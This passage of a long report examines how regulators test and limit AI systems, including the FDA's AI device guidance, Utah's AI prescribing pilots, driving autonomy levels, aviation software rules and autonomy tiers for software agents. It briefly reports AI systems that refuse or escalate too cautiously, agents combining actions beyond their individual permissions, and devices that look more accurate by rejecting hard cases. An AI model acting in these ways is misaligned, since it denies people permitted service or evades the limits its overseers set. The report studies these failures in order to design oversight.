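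For a device that produces a number, the draft recommends reporting the standard deviation of repeated results from the same patient and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Suppose an eye-screening program refers patients who score 0.60 or more to a specialist, and one patient scores 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62 in three tests. The standard deviation is only 0.02 and the coefficient of variation is 3.3%, but the program would refer this patient in two tests and send them home in the other. A patient who scores 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 has the same standard deviation and gets a referral every time. If the device acts on its own result, its maker also needs to report how often the decision changes, especially for patients near the cut-off.

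Testers don't establish the patient's true condition in a precision study, so the study is cheap but can't show whether the device is right. The draft presents it partly as preparation for the main clinical trial, which does compare the device's results with the true condition. A maker who reduces the variation first may improve the product and its chances in that trial. This makes sense because a device that often contradicts itself can't be very accurate.

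Repeatability in the draft also covers whether an image classifier keeps the same answer when someone rotates a picture or the light changes. The FDA expects changed answers to be common in software that uses an ordinary smartphone camera, such as an app that analyses skin lesions. Testing these products by rerunning a stored picture would miss most of the variation that patients experience.

### Performance criteria and the degree of automation

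The FDA's reviewers give accuracy more weight than repeatability. For a diagnostic device, the draft calls diagnostic accuracy the key performance assessment. The maker sets the criteria for success before the study begins and justifies them clinically. Developers must not see the test data or adjust the model in response to the results. These precautions address some of the same problems as the airline's use of new, secret claims for testing.

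The draft compares the limit of a 95% confidence interval with the performance goal, so a device can still fail when its average result meets the goal. Suppose the goal is to detect at least 85% of patients who have a disease. A device that detects 90 out of 100 fails because its lower limit is about 83%. A device that detects 270 out of 300 has the same detection rate but passes because its lower limit is about 86%. When a study includes several observations of each patient, the draft requires the analysis to account for the correlation between them, as the airline has to do when it runs its agent repeatedly on one claim.

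The draft also covers a problem for decision gates that arises when devices reject poor-quality images before making a diagnosis, since the rejected images may be the difficult ones. In the FDA's example, two skin-disease apps use the same diagnostic model, but the one that rejects more images looks more accurate because it avoids harder cases. The agency recommends checking how many cases the device rejects and recalculating the results with every rejected case counted as wrong.

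The same calculation would work for a device that runs several times on each patient and passes the case to a doctor when the answers differ. Suppose it passes on 80 of 1,000 patients and is right about 874 of the other 920. It is then right about 95% of the patients it handles, but only 87.4% of all patients get a correct answer without a doctor's help. The 95% figure matters to someone who receives an automatic answer, and the 87.4% figure matters to a clinic deciding how many doctors it still needs.

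The draft addresses autonomy in the device description, where makers should compare the device's degree of automation with how doctors currently do the job. They should also explain the intended degree of automation in the labelling. The draft has no numbered autonomy levels and doesn't tie autonomy to a repeatability score.

The degree of automation changes which evidence is most useful. If a doctor interprets the output, the main study may compare doctors working with and without the device, because an error matters less if the doctor catches it. For a more autonomous device, the FDA may put more emphasis on how well the software performs by itself. The draft also warns that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated, with little human interaction.

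### IDx-DR, an autonomous eye test

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result. It tests adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes and upload the pictures. If the pictures are good enough, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

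IDx, which developed the system, tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Specialists at an independent reading centre established the correct results from more detailed images. The company had set endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with more than mild disease whom the system detects, and specificity is the share of other patients whom it clears. The FDA's analysis covered 819 people.

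| True condition | System refers the patient | System clears the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or no retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 89.5%, both above the endpoints. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true value could be slightly below 85%. The test missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease. The FDA accepted this for a screening test used in clinics that might otherwise have no way to examine the retina, and for patients who would be tested again.

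Consistency had a smaller role. IDx-DR was a "locked" algorithm, which the FDA defined in a 2019 discussion paper on machine-learning software as one that gives the same result whenever it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. The agency said the machine-learning devices it had authorised until then were typically locked. IDx-DR would therefore always give the same result for the same stored image, and reviewers would have learned nothing about its accuracy by rerunning the image.

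The remaining variation came from taking the photographs. A precision study measures this variation by repeating the examination, including with different operators. The FDA's special controls for this type of device require clinical data on how much the output varies with the user and the camera. They also prohibit treating several samples from one patient as statistically independent without adequate justification. They don't set a minimum for agreement between repeated tests or a general minimum for accuracy.

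When patients are tested every year, the source of an error affects whether the next test is likely to correct it. If chance differences between photographs alone caused the software to miss 12.6% of patients with the disease, and the disease didn't change, it would miss only 1.6% two years in a row. If it missed them all because it couldn't recognise certain kinds of damage, it would miss the full 12.6% again. The real figure is probably in between, and in some patients the disease will have become easier to detect by the second test. A precision study is more useful for estimating how many errors a repeat examination could correct than as a safety score.

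### Planned changes

A locked device stays the same until its maker updates it, but makers want to improve their models. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, their expected benefits and risks, and how it will develop and test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without another submission.

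Suppose the maker of an eye-screening system wants to support a second camera. Its plan could require a study in which staff photograph the same patients with both cameras. The plan could also limit how many referrals could change and set a minimum sensitivity for the second camera's pictures. If the updated system failed either test, the maker couldn't release it under the plan.

The plan covers changes the maker has specified. It would be much harder to apply to a medical product that runs on another company's language model if that company updates the model without notice. Under the 2025 draft, makers should record which version they tested and assess any differences from the version they release. A maker can do this only if it controls the version or its supplier reports every change.

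Even an unchanged model can perform worse when the patients or equipment change. The draft suggests that makers write a plan for monitoring performance, the mix of patients and the quality of incoming data, and for correcting problems. The FDA doesn't generally require such a plan for devices that enter the market through substantial equivalence, but it can make monitoring a condition of approval for a high-risk device or include it in the special controls for a new device type.

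### Generative AI and the competency approach

The idea of a locked algorithm doesn't fit a language model that samples its answers. According to HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026), generative systems accept open-ended requests and can respond differently to similar inputs. The statistics in the 2025 draft are also hard to apply to these systems. Testers can calculate a standard deviation for probability scores, but to compare paragraphs of medical advice they first have to decide which differences matter.

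In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by October 19. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA page that introduces the paper, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. MedTech Dive reports that no device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the agency is seeking comments before it has much experience with such products.

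The FDA's discussion paper assesses risk along two axes, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One runs from output that only informs people to autonomous action, and the other measures the consequences of a wrong output. This is close to the international categories of 2014, but the first axis now explicitly ends at autonomous action. A system that explains a blood test and one that changes a patient's insulin dose could use the same model and still need very different evidence.

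The paper discusses a competency-based approach to evaluating products before they reach the market. The FDA (2026) compares it in a press release to how physicians are trained and assessed. The law firm Katten writes in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the approach would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. This makes sense for a product that can answer thousands of kinds of question, since no maker could run a separate trial for each.

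The comparison with doctors has limits, because an examiner who gives a candidate the same question five times learns mostly about the candidate's memory. A tester can put one question to a model in five fresh sessions and require a correct answer in all of them, as pass^5 does. Consistent answers on exam questions wouldn't establish that the model is consistent on real hospital decisions, where the repeated-run studies found much more variation, so confirmation in clinical use would need repeated cases too.

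Variation also makes monitoring harder, because the maker has to tell a changed model from ordinary variation, as the airline does in its daily check. A baseline of repeated answers recorded before launch would help, and this may be the most practical use of a consistency measurement under the FDA's approach. Katten also discusses monitoring non-deterministic systems.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) groups the discussion paper's 26 questions under risk, competency, monitoring, agentic systems and master files for foundation models. A master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential technical information that device makers can refer to in their own submissions. The developer of a general-purpose model could use one to document its tests and versions, which might ease the problem of updates by another company. Medical technology firms are waiting to see how the FDA would judge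 whether these devices work and keep working after release, according to MedTech Dive.

### Utah's prescription refill pilot

Utah has adopted something much closer to a staged gate. The state can suspend or modify some of its rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. Under this programme, Doctronic began offering automated prescription renewals in early 2026. Its system covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can renew an existing prescription for up to 90 days but can't start a new treatment or renew controlled drugs.

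A patient confirms their identity, and a chatbot asks about symptoms, other medicines and changes in medical history. If the system can't renew the prescription, the patient can speak to a doctor. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, the company's doctors authorise the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system may prescribe alone and doctors check a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a later phase with further random sampling.

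*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary published in March, instead describes the opening stage as the first 250 patients. If doctors found no errors in 250 independent renewals, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.2%. This limit would apply separately to each drug class if each had 250 renewals, but if the stage covered 250 patients in total, some classes might have only a few cases.

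A state spokesperson told Axios that, in Doctronic's data from before the launch, the system's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Agreement was lower in the first five months of live use. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They considered 69% of the remaining cases rightly escalated and 31% overly cautious. The sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

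The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests. It assumes that the 69% holds for every request the system didn't renew.

| System's recommendation | Requests | Doctor agrees | Doctor disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 |
| Don't renew | 280 | 193 | 87 |
| Total | 1,000 | 848 | 152 |

Overall agreement is about 85%, but the two kinds of disagreement have different consequences. In the 87 overly cautious cases, the patient has to see a doctor. In the other 65, the system would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted more information. A Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would reduce the number of overly cautious cases but could increase the number of the other kind, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to judge the change.

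Doctronic also reports a higher figure. When a doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. This count is lenient because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the system, so the review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. If two doctors each queried a random 9% of renewals, at least one would approve 99%, while both would approve only 83%. The 97% does show that doctors disagree with one another about these cases, which makes agreement with any one doctor an imperfect measure of correctness.

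About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In a status report on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said the disagreements Doctronic analysed carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It also said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its opening phase, with doctors authorising every prescription.

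Doctors' organisations objected to the pilot itself. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) reports criticism from the head of the American Medical Association. In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended immediately and complained that it had learned of the partnership only after the system was live. State officials replied that they vet every company's safety plan thoroughly, and later set up a joint working group with the board. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook.

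Lawyers have asked whether the system is practising medicine without a licence, since normally only licensed professionals may make clinical judgements and prescribe drugs. Doctronic has partly settled who is responsible. According to an expert quoted in Drug Topics (2026), a company doctor will remain the listed prescriber even when the AI decides alone, and Doctronic accepts liability for problems the system causes. That liability gives the company a financial reason to be careful, but a doctor's name will still appear on prescriptions that no doctor has checked.

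### Utah's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI can issue new prescriptions as well as refills. The system treats mild to moderate acne in adults and offers only topical treatments. Patients answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The system can then choose only from treatment plans that the company has approved in advance.

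In Utah's pilot of AI prescribing for acne, doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The system then prescribes on its own, and doctors review its decisions afterwards each day. This stage lasts until about the 500th patient, though KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it covers about another 500 patients. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) also reports the company's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases before the launch.

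The stages gradually withdraw human approval, as a system gate would, but the published descriptions define them by numbers of patients, which don't set a level of performance the system must reach. A system that makes an unacceptable recommendation for 1% of patients has a 37% chance of getting through 100 patients without making one. Even if it makes none, that result would support only the claim that the rate is below about 3%. If doctors disagree with 4% of recommendations, as the company's figure allows, they would expect to reject about four in 100, and the decision to continue would depend on how serious those four were.

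Low stakes make this amount of testing easier to defend. An unsuitable acne cream is usually less harmful than a wrong dose of heart medicine, and the patient can stop using it. Patients have weekly check-ins, and the company's clinicians take over if the treatment isn't working. But the check-ins are less likely to help if the system has treated the wrong condition and the patient believes the treatment needs more time.

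The weekly sample protects less well against rare errors. If doctors checked a random 10% of prescriptions and the system had made five dangerous ones, they would have only a 41% chance of seeing at least one. Checking more of the unusual cases would improve the odds, but doctors would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

The state's contract adds controls that don't depend on the sample. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla can offer only the services in its approved proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment. The company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the authorised outputs. It must also provide data for reporting and evaluation. The agreement states that it doesn't endorse the technology,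 and federal law still applies.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. Utah's permission therefore doesn't settle whether Nolla's system meets FDA requirements. Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot and received permission. The exemption for decision-support software seems a poor fit, because the system analyses photographs and can prescribe before any professional reviews the basis of its choice.

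### Agreement with doctors and agreement with itself

The performance figures published for both Utah pilots measure agreement with doctors rather than self-consistency. For Doctronic's renewals, suppose each case has a fixed doctor's answer and each run of the system disagrees with it 15% of the time. Two runs could then disagree with each other on anywhere from 0% to 30% of requests. At 0%, the system would make the same choices every time, including the ones doctors reject, while at 30% many patients could get a different answer by asking again.

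The 96% agreement rate is an even poorer measure of Nolla's consistency, because several acne treatments may be acceptable for one patient. A doctor could approve one cream and would have approved a different one if the system had suggested it. Nolla could therefore reach 96% agreement whether it always chose the same treatment or chose at random among acceptable ones. This variation may not matter much for acne, but a doctor would struggle to explain why two people with the same skin received different prescriptions.

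Variation is more worrying when a patient wants a particular answer. Unless Doctronic's system recognised repeated requests, a patient could keep asking for a renewal that it should refuse until one run approved it. A doctor reviewing one run per patient would usually miss this, but running the same request several times would expose it. Repeated runs would not reveal the error if the system wrongly approved a renewal every time, but comparing its decisions with doctors' decisions can.

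Utah could add the missing measurement with little extra work. Nolla could run its system another four times on the records of the first 100 patients, which means 400 runs and no extra prescriptions. The system chooses from a fixed list, so a computer could compare the choices without interpreting free text. The company could also ask patients for a second set of photographs and compare the results, which would test the effects of lighting and camera angle that the FDA warns about in its 2025 draft. Doctors would then need to review only the cases where the treatment changed, and decide whether the alternatives were equally good or one was a mistake.

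## Autonomy levels in vehicles and aircraft

Utah's pilot programs phase out human approval in stages without stating how well the system must perform at each stage. Regulators of cars and aircraft have worked on the same problem for longer. Cars have a detailed scale of autonomy, but a car's level on it doesn't determine whether the car is allowed on the road.

### The six levels of SAE J3016

SAE International, an engineering standards organisation, publishes J3016, the best-known scale of machine autonomy. The levels depend on who drives, who watches the road and who takes over when the system can't continue.

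| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | System does one of the two, person does the other | Person | Person |
| 2 | System does both | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in stated conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

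Emergency braking is level 0 because it acts only momentarily. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is level 1. The biggest change is from level 2 to level 3, because at level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must still respond when the car signals them to take over.

Level 3 and 4 systems work only within an operational design domain, the stated conditions they are designed for, such as certain streets in dry weather. When a level 4 car can't continue, it has to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe.

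J3016 assigns levels by the role the designers intend for the system and doesn't require a test of how well the system performs it. A prototype designed to drive itself without human help is level 4 even if it crashes often. California's Department of Motor Vehicles takes the same approach in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which counts a car as autonomous if it can operate at level 3, 4 or 5 or if its maker designed it to do so. The car still counts as autonomous when a test driver is in the seat.

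The autonomy level affects how much harm an error is likely to do. At level 2, the driver is supposed to catch the system's mistakes. Drivers have much less reason to watch a car that has held its lane on 999 bends than one that drifts on one bend in 20, so greater consistency can make the remaining errors more dangerous.

Separate rules determine whether a system may be used. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers approval of level 2 driver assistance. California's permit system starts at level 3.

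### California's permits

California adopted its current rules on April 28, 2026. A company that wants to run driverless cars there needs three permits in turn. The table gives the requirements for light vehicles.

| Permit | Person in the driver's seat | Miles on public roads beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Trained test driver | None |
| Driverless testing | Not required | 50,000 with a test driver |
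| Deployment | Not required | 50,000 without a driver |

Before the first step, the maker tests the car in controlled conditions that match its operational design domain as closely as practical, and decides for itself that the car is safe enough for public roads. The maker also shows that it could pay $5 million in damages. It can't charge passengers during testing.

For every permit, the maker submits a safety case covering up to 14 subjects, including testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and incident handling. The DMV can have outside experts review it. The federal approach is very different. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the federal road safety agency has encouraged voluntary self-assessments for nearly a decade but neither approves nor comments on them, and makers have mostly submitted general descriptions of their products.

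To move to driverless testing, the maker reports its mileage and the past year's collisions, hard braking and system failures. It must also set up a communication link to remote staff and explain what happens if the link fails. For deployment, the maker submits more driving data, including any occasions when a driverless car got stuck in a traffic lane. The DMV must then be satisfied that the system doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Covington points out that the rules don't define that term. Robotaxi companies must also meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements.

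The mileage requirement sets a minimum amount of experience but no limit on crashes. The distance is also far too short to establish safety statistically. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles in the Waymo study described earlier, a car has an 82% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that hundreds of millions of miles would be needed to assess the risk of deaths, so the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case.

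The DMV requires 500,000 miles at each step for heavy trucks, ten times as many as for light vehicles. This fits the principle of requiring more evidence where a failure would do more damage, but it is still too few miles to estimate the rate of deaths reliably.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* doesn't require a manufacturer applying for deployment to test a car in the same situation several times and report how often its behaviour changes. The manufacturer couldn't repeat a situation exactly on a public road, because traffic and light vary, but it could do so in simulation and include the results in its safety case as testing evidence.

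### Changes after the permit

A maker needs an amended deployment permit for seven kinds of change:

- a different SAE level
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new area
- the removal of a stated restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours of operation

The application for a light vehicle requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. An ordinary software update does not require this application, even though it could alter the car's behaviour everywhere it drives. The maker must also promise to issue updates when safety or a change in traffic law requires them. Requiring the maker to repeat a full consistency test for every new version would conflict with this duty, because it would delay safety fixes. A shorter retest of what the update could have affected would be a reasonable compromise.

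Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits don't expire. The DMV relies on continued reporting, and can respond to a problem by reducing the number of cars, the area or the hours of operation, or by requiring a test driver in the car again. It can also suspend a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) describes these restrictions as targeted tools. The airline could restrict its refund agent in a similar way, such as by requiring the clerk's approval again for one kind of claim while the agent continues to handle the others.

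### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations for automated driving systems. One is for countries that recognise each other's approvals of vehicle types. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries with different regulatory systems, such as the United States, can use as a basis for national rules.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules were expected to take effect within about a month, but the process is slower for the regulation on approvals. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

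The maker must run an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design through use. It must also present a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and real-road driving, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes. After launch, the maker must monitor the cars and report on their performance, and each car must record safety-relevant data.

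The rules require the system to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver, but the draft set no single performance metric, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to an official summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply the human standard, without presuming that one method is better than another. One company might compare crash rates, while another might simulate how quickly an attentive driver would brake. This flexibility makes it harder to train a system to pass one known test. But two companies could meet the same standard with evidence that is hard to compare, so the result depends heavily on the assessors' skill.

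None of these requirements sets a minimum score for repeatability, but a maker would still need repeated runs to meet the requirement that its simulation be credible. If a car brakes at 30 metres in a simulated test and in a single track run, the match may be luck. If ten track runs range from 22 to 38 metres, a simulation that always gives 30 leaves out variation that could decide whether the car hits a pedestrian.

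### One mistake, two cars

On December 11, 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed facing backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The damage was minor. Waymo announced a recall of 444 vehicles in February 2024, explaining that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions.

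Two cars with the same software met the same unusual load minutes apart and made the same mistake, so a self-consistency measure would have shown full agreement. Events in traffic rarely resemble a repeated-run test this closely.

The two crashes show that one mistake can recur across a fleet, as it would across refund claims if a single agent replaced the airline's 20 clerks. They don't prove that every Waymo car would have failed, since there would be no reports of cars that passed the pickup safely.

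As with a clause that an agent misreads, one correction could fix the problem everywhere. But Waymo installed the update between December 20 and January 12, and any car still waiting for it could have repeated the mistake. Limiting the size of a new fleet, or the number of refunds an agent can pay in a day, reduces the damage a shared error can do before it is fixed.

### Why flight software must be deterministic

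Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. Given the same inputs and internal state, the program must produce the same outputs within a known time.

Timing matters because a late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one. A control computer that adjusts the tail 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each calculation. When a calculation takes 40 milliseconds, the aircraft flies on old commands in the meantime, even if most calculations take only five.

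Determinism also allows engineers to rely on their tests. A laboratory test showing that a program handles a stalled engine correctly applies in flight only if the program responds the same way there. Many aircraft also run several computers in parallel and compare their outputs to find a faulty one. If healthy computers produced different outputs from the same inputs, the comparison would either raise false alarms or have to tolerate differences large enough to hide a real fault.

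This kind of comparison can catch broken hardware but not a mistake in a shared program. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket lost its main and backup guidance units within a tenth of a second of each other and broke up less than a minute after launch. The two units had behaved consistently because they ran the same software, and both failed on the same number, which was too large for the software to store.

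### Failure rates tied to severity

Aviation regulators therefore combine determinism with limits based on the worst effect of a failure. They use roughly this scale for large aircraft. The last column gives the corresponding level in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours, as a guide | D |
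| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours | A |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from the airliner accident rate at the time, which was about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible types of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of that rate, which is one per billion hours. The limit therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

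Butler and Finelli calculated that nobody can demonstrate that rate for software by testing. Regulators accept this and don't ask developers to assign their software a failure probability. Instead, the severity class determines how strictly developers have to work. DO-178C has 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D.

Developers working to the standard trace the code to written requirements and test it against them. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the landing gear retracts only when the aircraft is airborne and the lever is up, they need at least three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false while the other is true. This evidence concerns whether the program does what it is supposed to do, which repeated runs can't establish.

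### How Europe's aviation regulator treats machine learning

A neural network can't satisfy this standard in the usual way, because its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers and engineers can't trace each of them to a requirement. They could test every line of the code that multiplies those numbers and still learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises a runway. The problem has little to do with consistency, since a network can return the same output for the same input every time if its parameters are fixed and the order of its arithmetic is controlled.

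The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a different kind of evidence in a series of concept papers. It sorts machine learning systems into three levels, each with two parts:

- **Level 1, assistance.** The system helps a person take in information (1A) or choose what to do (1B).
- **Level 2, teamwork.** The system carries out some decisions and actions, either under the direction of a person (2A) or by sharing the work more flexibly (2B).
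- **Level 3, advanced automation.** The system decides and acts with a person as a safeguard (3A) or without supervision (3B).

These levels describe roles, as J3016's do, but EASA also uses them to decide what evidence a developer needs. It requires more evidence at higher levels and when a possible failure would be more severe. EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2, so it offers no route to approval for a system that acts without supervision.

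The agency asks for what it calls learning assurance instead of tracing every part of the software. The developer defines the operational design domain and shows that the training and test data cover it. A team then checks the trained model on data it kept separate and estimates how well the results will hold for new inputs. The guidance covers models that stop learning before they enter service, so the version in the aircraft is the one the developer tested. If the developer can't explain the model well enough, it has to add other protections, such as a monitor or a conventional backup.

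Consistency here is a stricter requirement than getting the same result from repeated runs. Developers examine whether small changes in the training data would produce a very different model, and whether small changes in the input would produce a very different output. A camera system that finds the runway in one image should also find it in a slightly darker one.

### What other AI systems can borrow

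The idea of an operational design domain transfers well to AI agents. The airline could limit its agent to claims in English, for tickets bought directly, under fare rules that the test covered. California makes companies certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside the stated conditions. Likewise, the airline should use software to prevent the agent from handling other claims, rather than instruct the agent to avoid them.

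Limits based on what a claim says will be harder to enforce than limits based on location. A car can compare its position with a map, but a person or a system has to read a claim to determine whether it involves a bereavement or an unfamiliar kind of fare. If the agent does the reading, it may consistently mistake excluded claims for ordinary ones. Limits based on ticket type, amount and booking channel are safer because the airline can check them in its database.

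A fallback is easier to provide for a refund agent than for a self-driving car, because an agent that can't continue can leave the claim unpaid and pass it to a clerk, while a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new danger. The agent still needs a way to finish or undo a half-completed action, such as a cancelled booking with no refund. Enough people also have to be available to take over. California makes self-driving car companies explain how they decide how many remote assistants they need, and an airline faces a similar staffing question, since a storm that cancels 300 flights could send thousands of unusual claims to its clerks in one day.

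Severity classes may be the most useful of the three. The airline could treat a badly worded message as minor, a wrong $40 refund as major and an unrecoverable $4,000 payment as the most serious class, then apply aviation's budget method. If it accepts ten of the most serious errors a year in 100,000 claims, and there are 20 ways for one to happen, each can occur at most once in 200,000 claims. By the rule of three, the airline would need 600,000 error-free trials, or six years of claims, to demonstrate that rate for just one of them. As in aviation, testing alone can't support such a limit, but a payment cap that the agent can't override or a clerk's approval for any new bank account could.

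The older aviation standard applies poorly to language models. It depends on complete requirements, code that engineers can trace, and control over every change. An airline that rents a language model from another company has none of these for the model, although it can have them for the ordinary software that checks and sends the payments. Making the model deterministic would give it one property of flight software, but not the evidence that makes that property useful.

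The driving levels are also too simple for an agent with many tools. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) adapts the levels of J3016 and EASA to financial agents, but points out that agents can take a much wider range of actions than a vehicle carrying passengers between two places. A refund agent might answer questions on its own, need approval for payments and have no access to passport data, so a single level for the whole agent would not describe its permissions accurately.

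## Autonomy tiers for software agents

Hsu and colleagues replace the single level with a four-part description called an Agent Reliability Profile, which they circulated for comment in September 2026 as a working draft for financial services. Hsu, a former Acting Comptroller of the Currency (a US bank regulator), now works with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The draft covers what a bank should test before it trusts an agent and how it should record the results, but each bank has to choose its own minimum scores and number of repeated runs.

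### The operating boundary

In a Profile, the bank claims that one deployed agent works reliably inside a stated boundary. The table shows the boundary's four parts, with entries the airline might write for its refund agent.

| Part | What it covers | Possible entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | What the agent does alone and who takes over | A clerk approves every payment |
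| Operational design domain | The use, data, customers, country and cost of failure | Claims in English for tickets bought directly |
| Action classes | Kinds of action the agent may and may not take | May read bookings and draft rulings, may not change fare rules |
| Control envelope | The limits around the agent | Payment cap, restricted access, a log of every tool call |

The claim covers a single deployment, so the airline needs two Profiles if it runs the same agent in a test system where it can only read bookings and in a live system where it can make payments.

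Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, from reading data to creating other agents, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Judged on actions alone, an agent that reads records without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. Several agents can also do together what none of them is allowed to do alone. For example, one might look up an account, another prepare a payment and a third submit it. A Profile for such a group has to cover the combined action.

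The tiers resemble the driving levels in SAE J3016. Each tier depends on what the agent does and who or what takes over when it can't continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, takes no action | Nobody needs to, since a person does the work | Suggests a ruling, and the clerk enters it |
| T1 | Assists with single actions when asked | The person, at every step | Drafts one message that the clerk edits and sends |
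| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with approval for every material action | The person, at every step | Prepares the refund and waits for the clerk |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | The person, when the system asks | Pays ordinary claims and hands over unusual ones |
| T4 | Acts within limits with no approval at the time | The system, by moving to a tested safe state | Pays within a cap that software enforces |

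A deployment gets the status U, for unprofiled, if nobody has specified its limits or fallback. The bank then has to fix the gap, suspend the agent or formally accept the risk.

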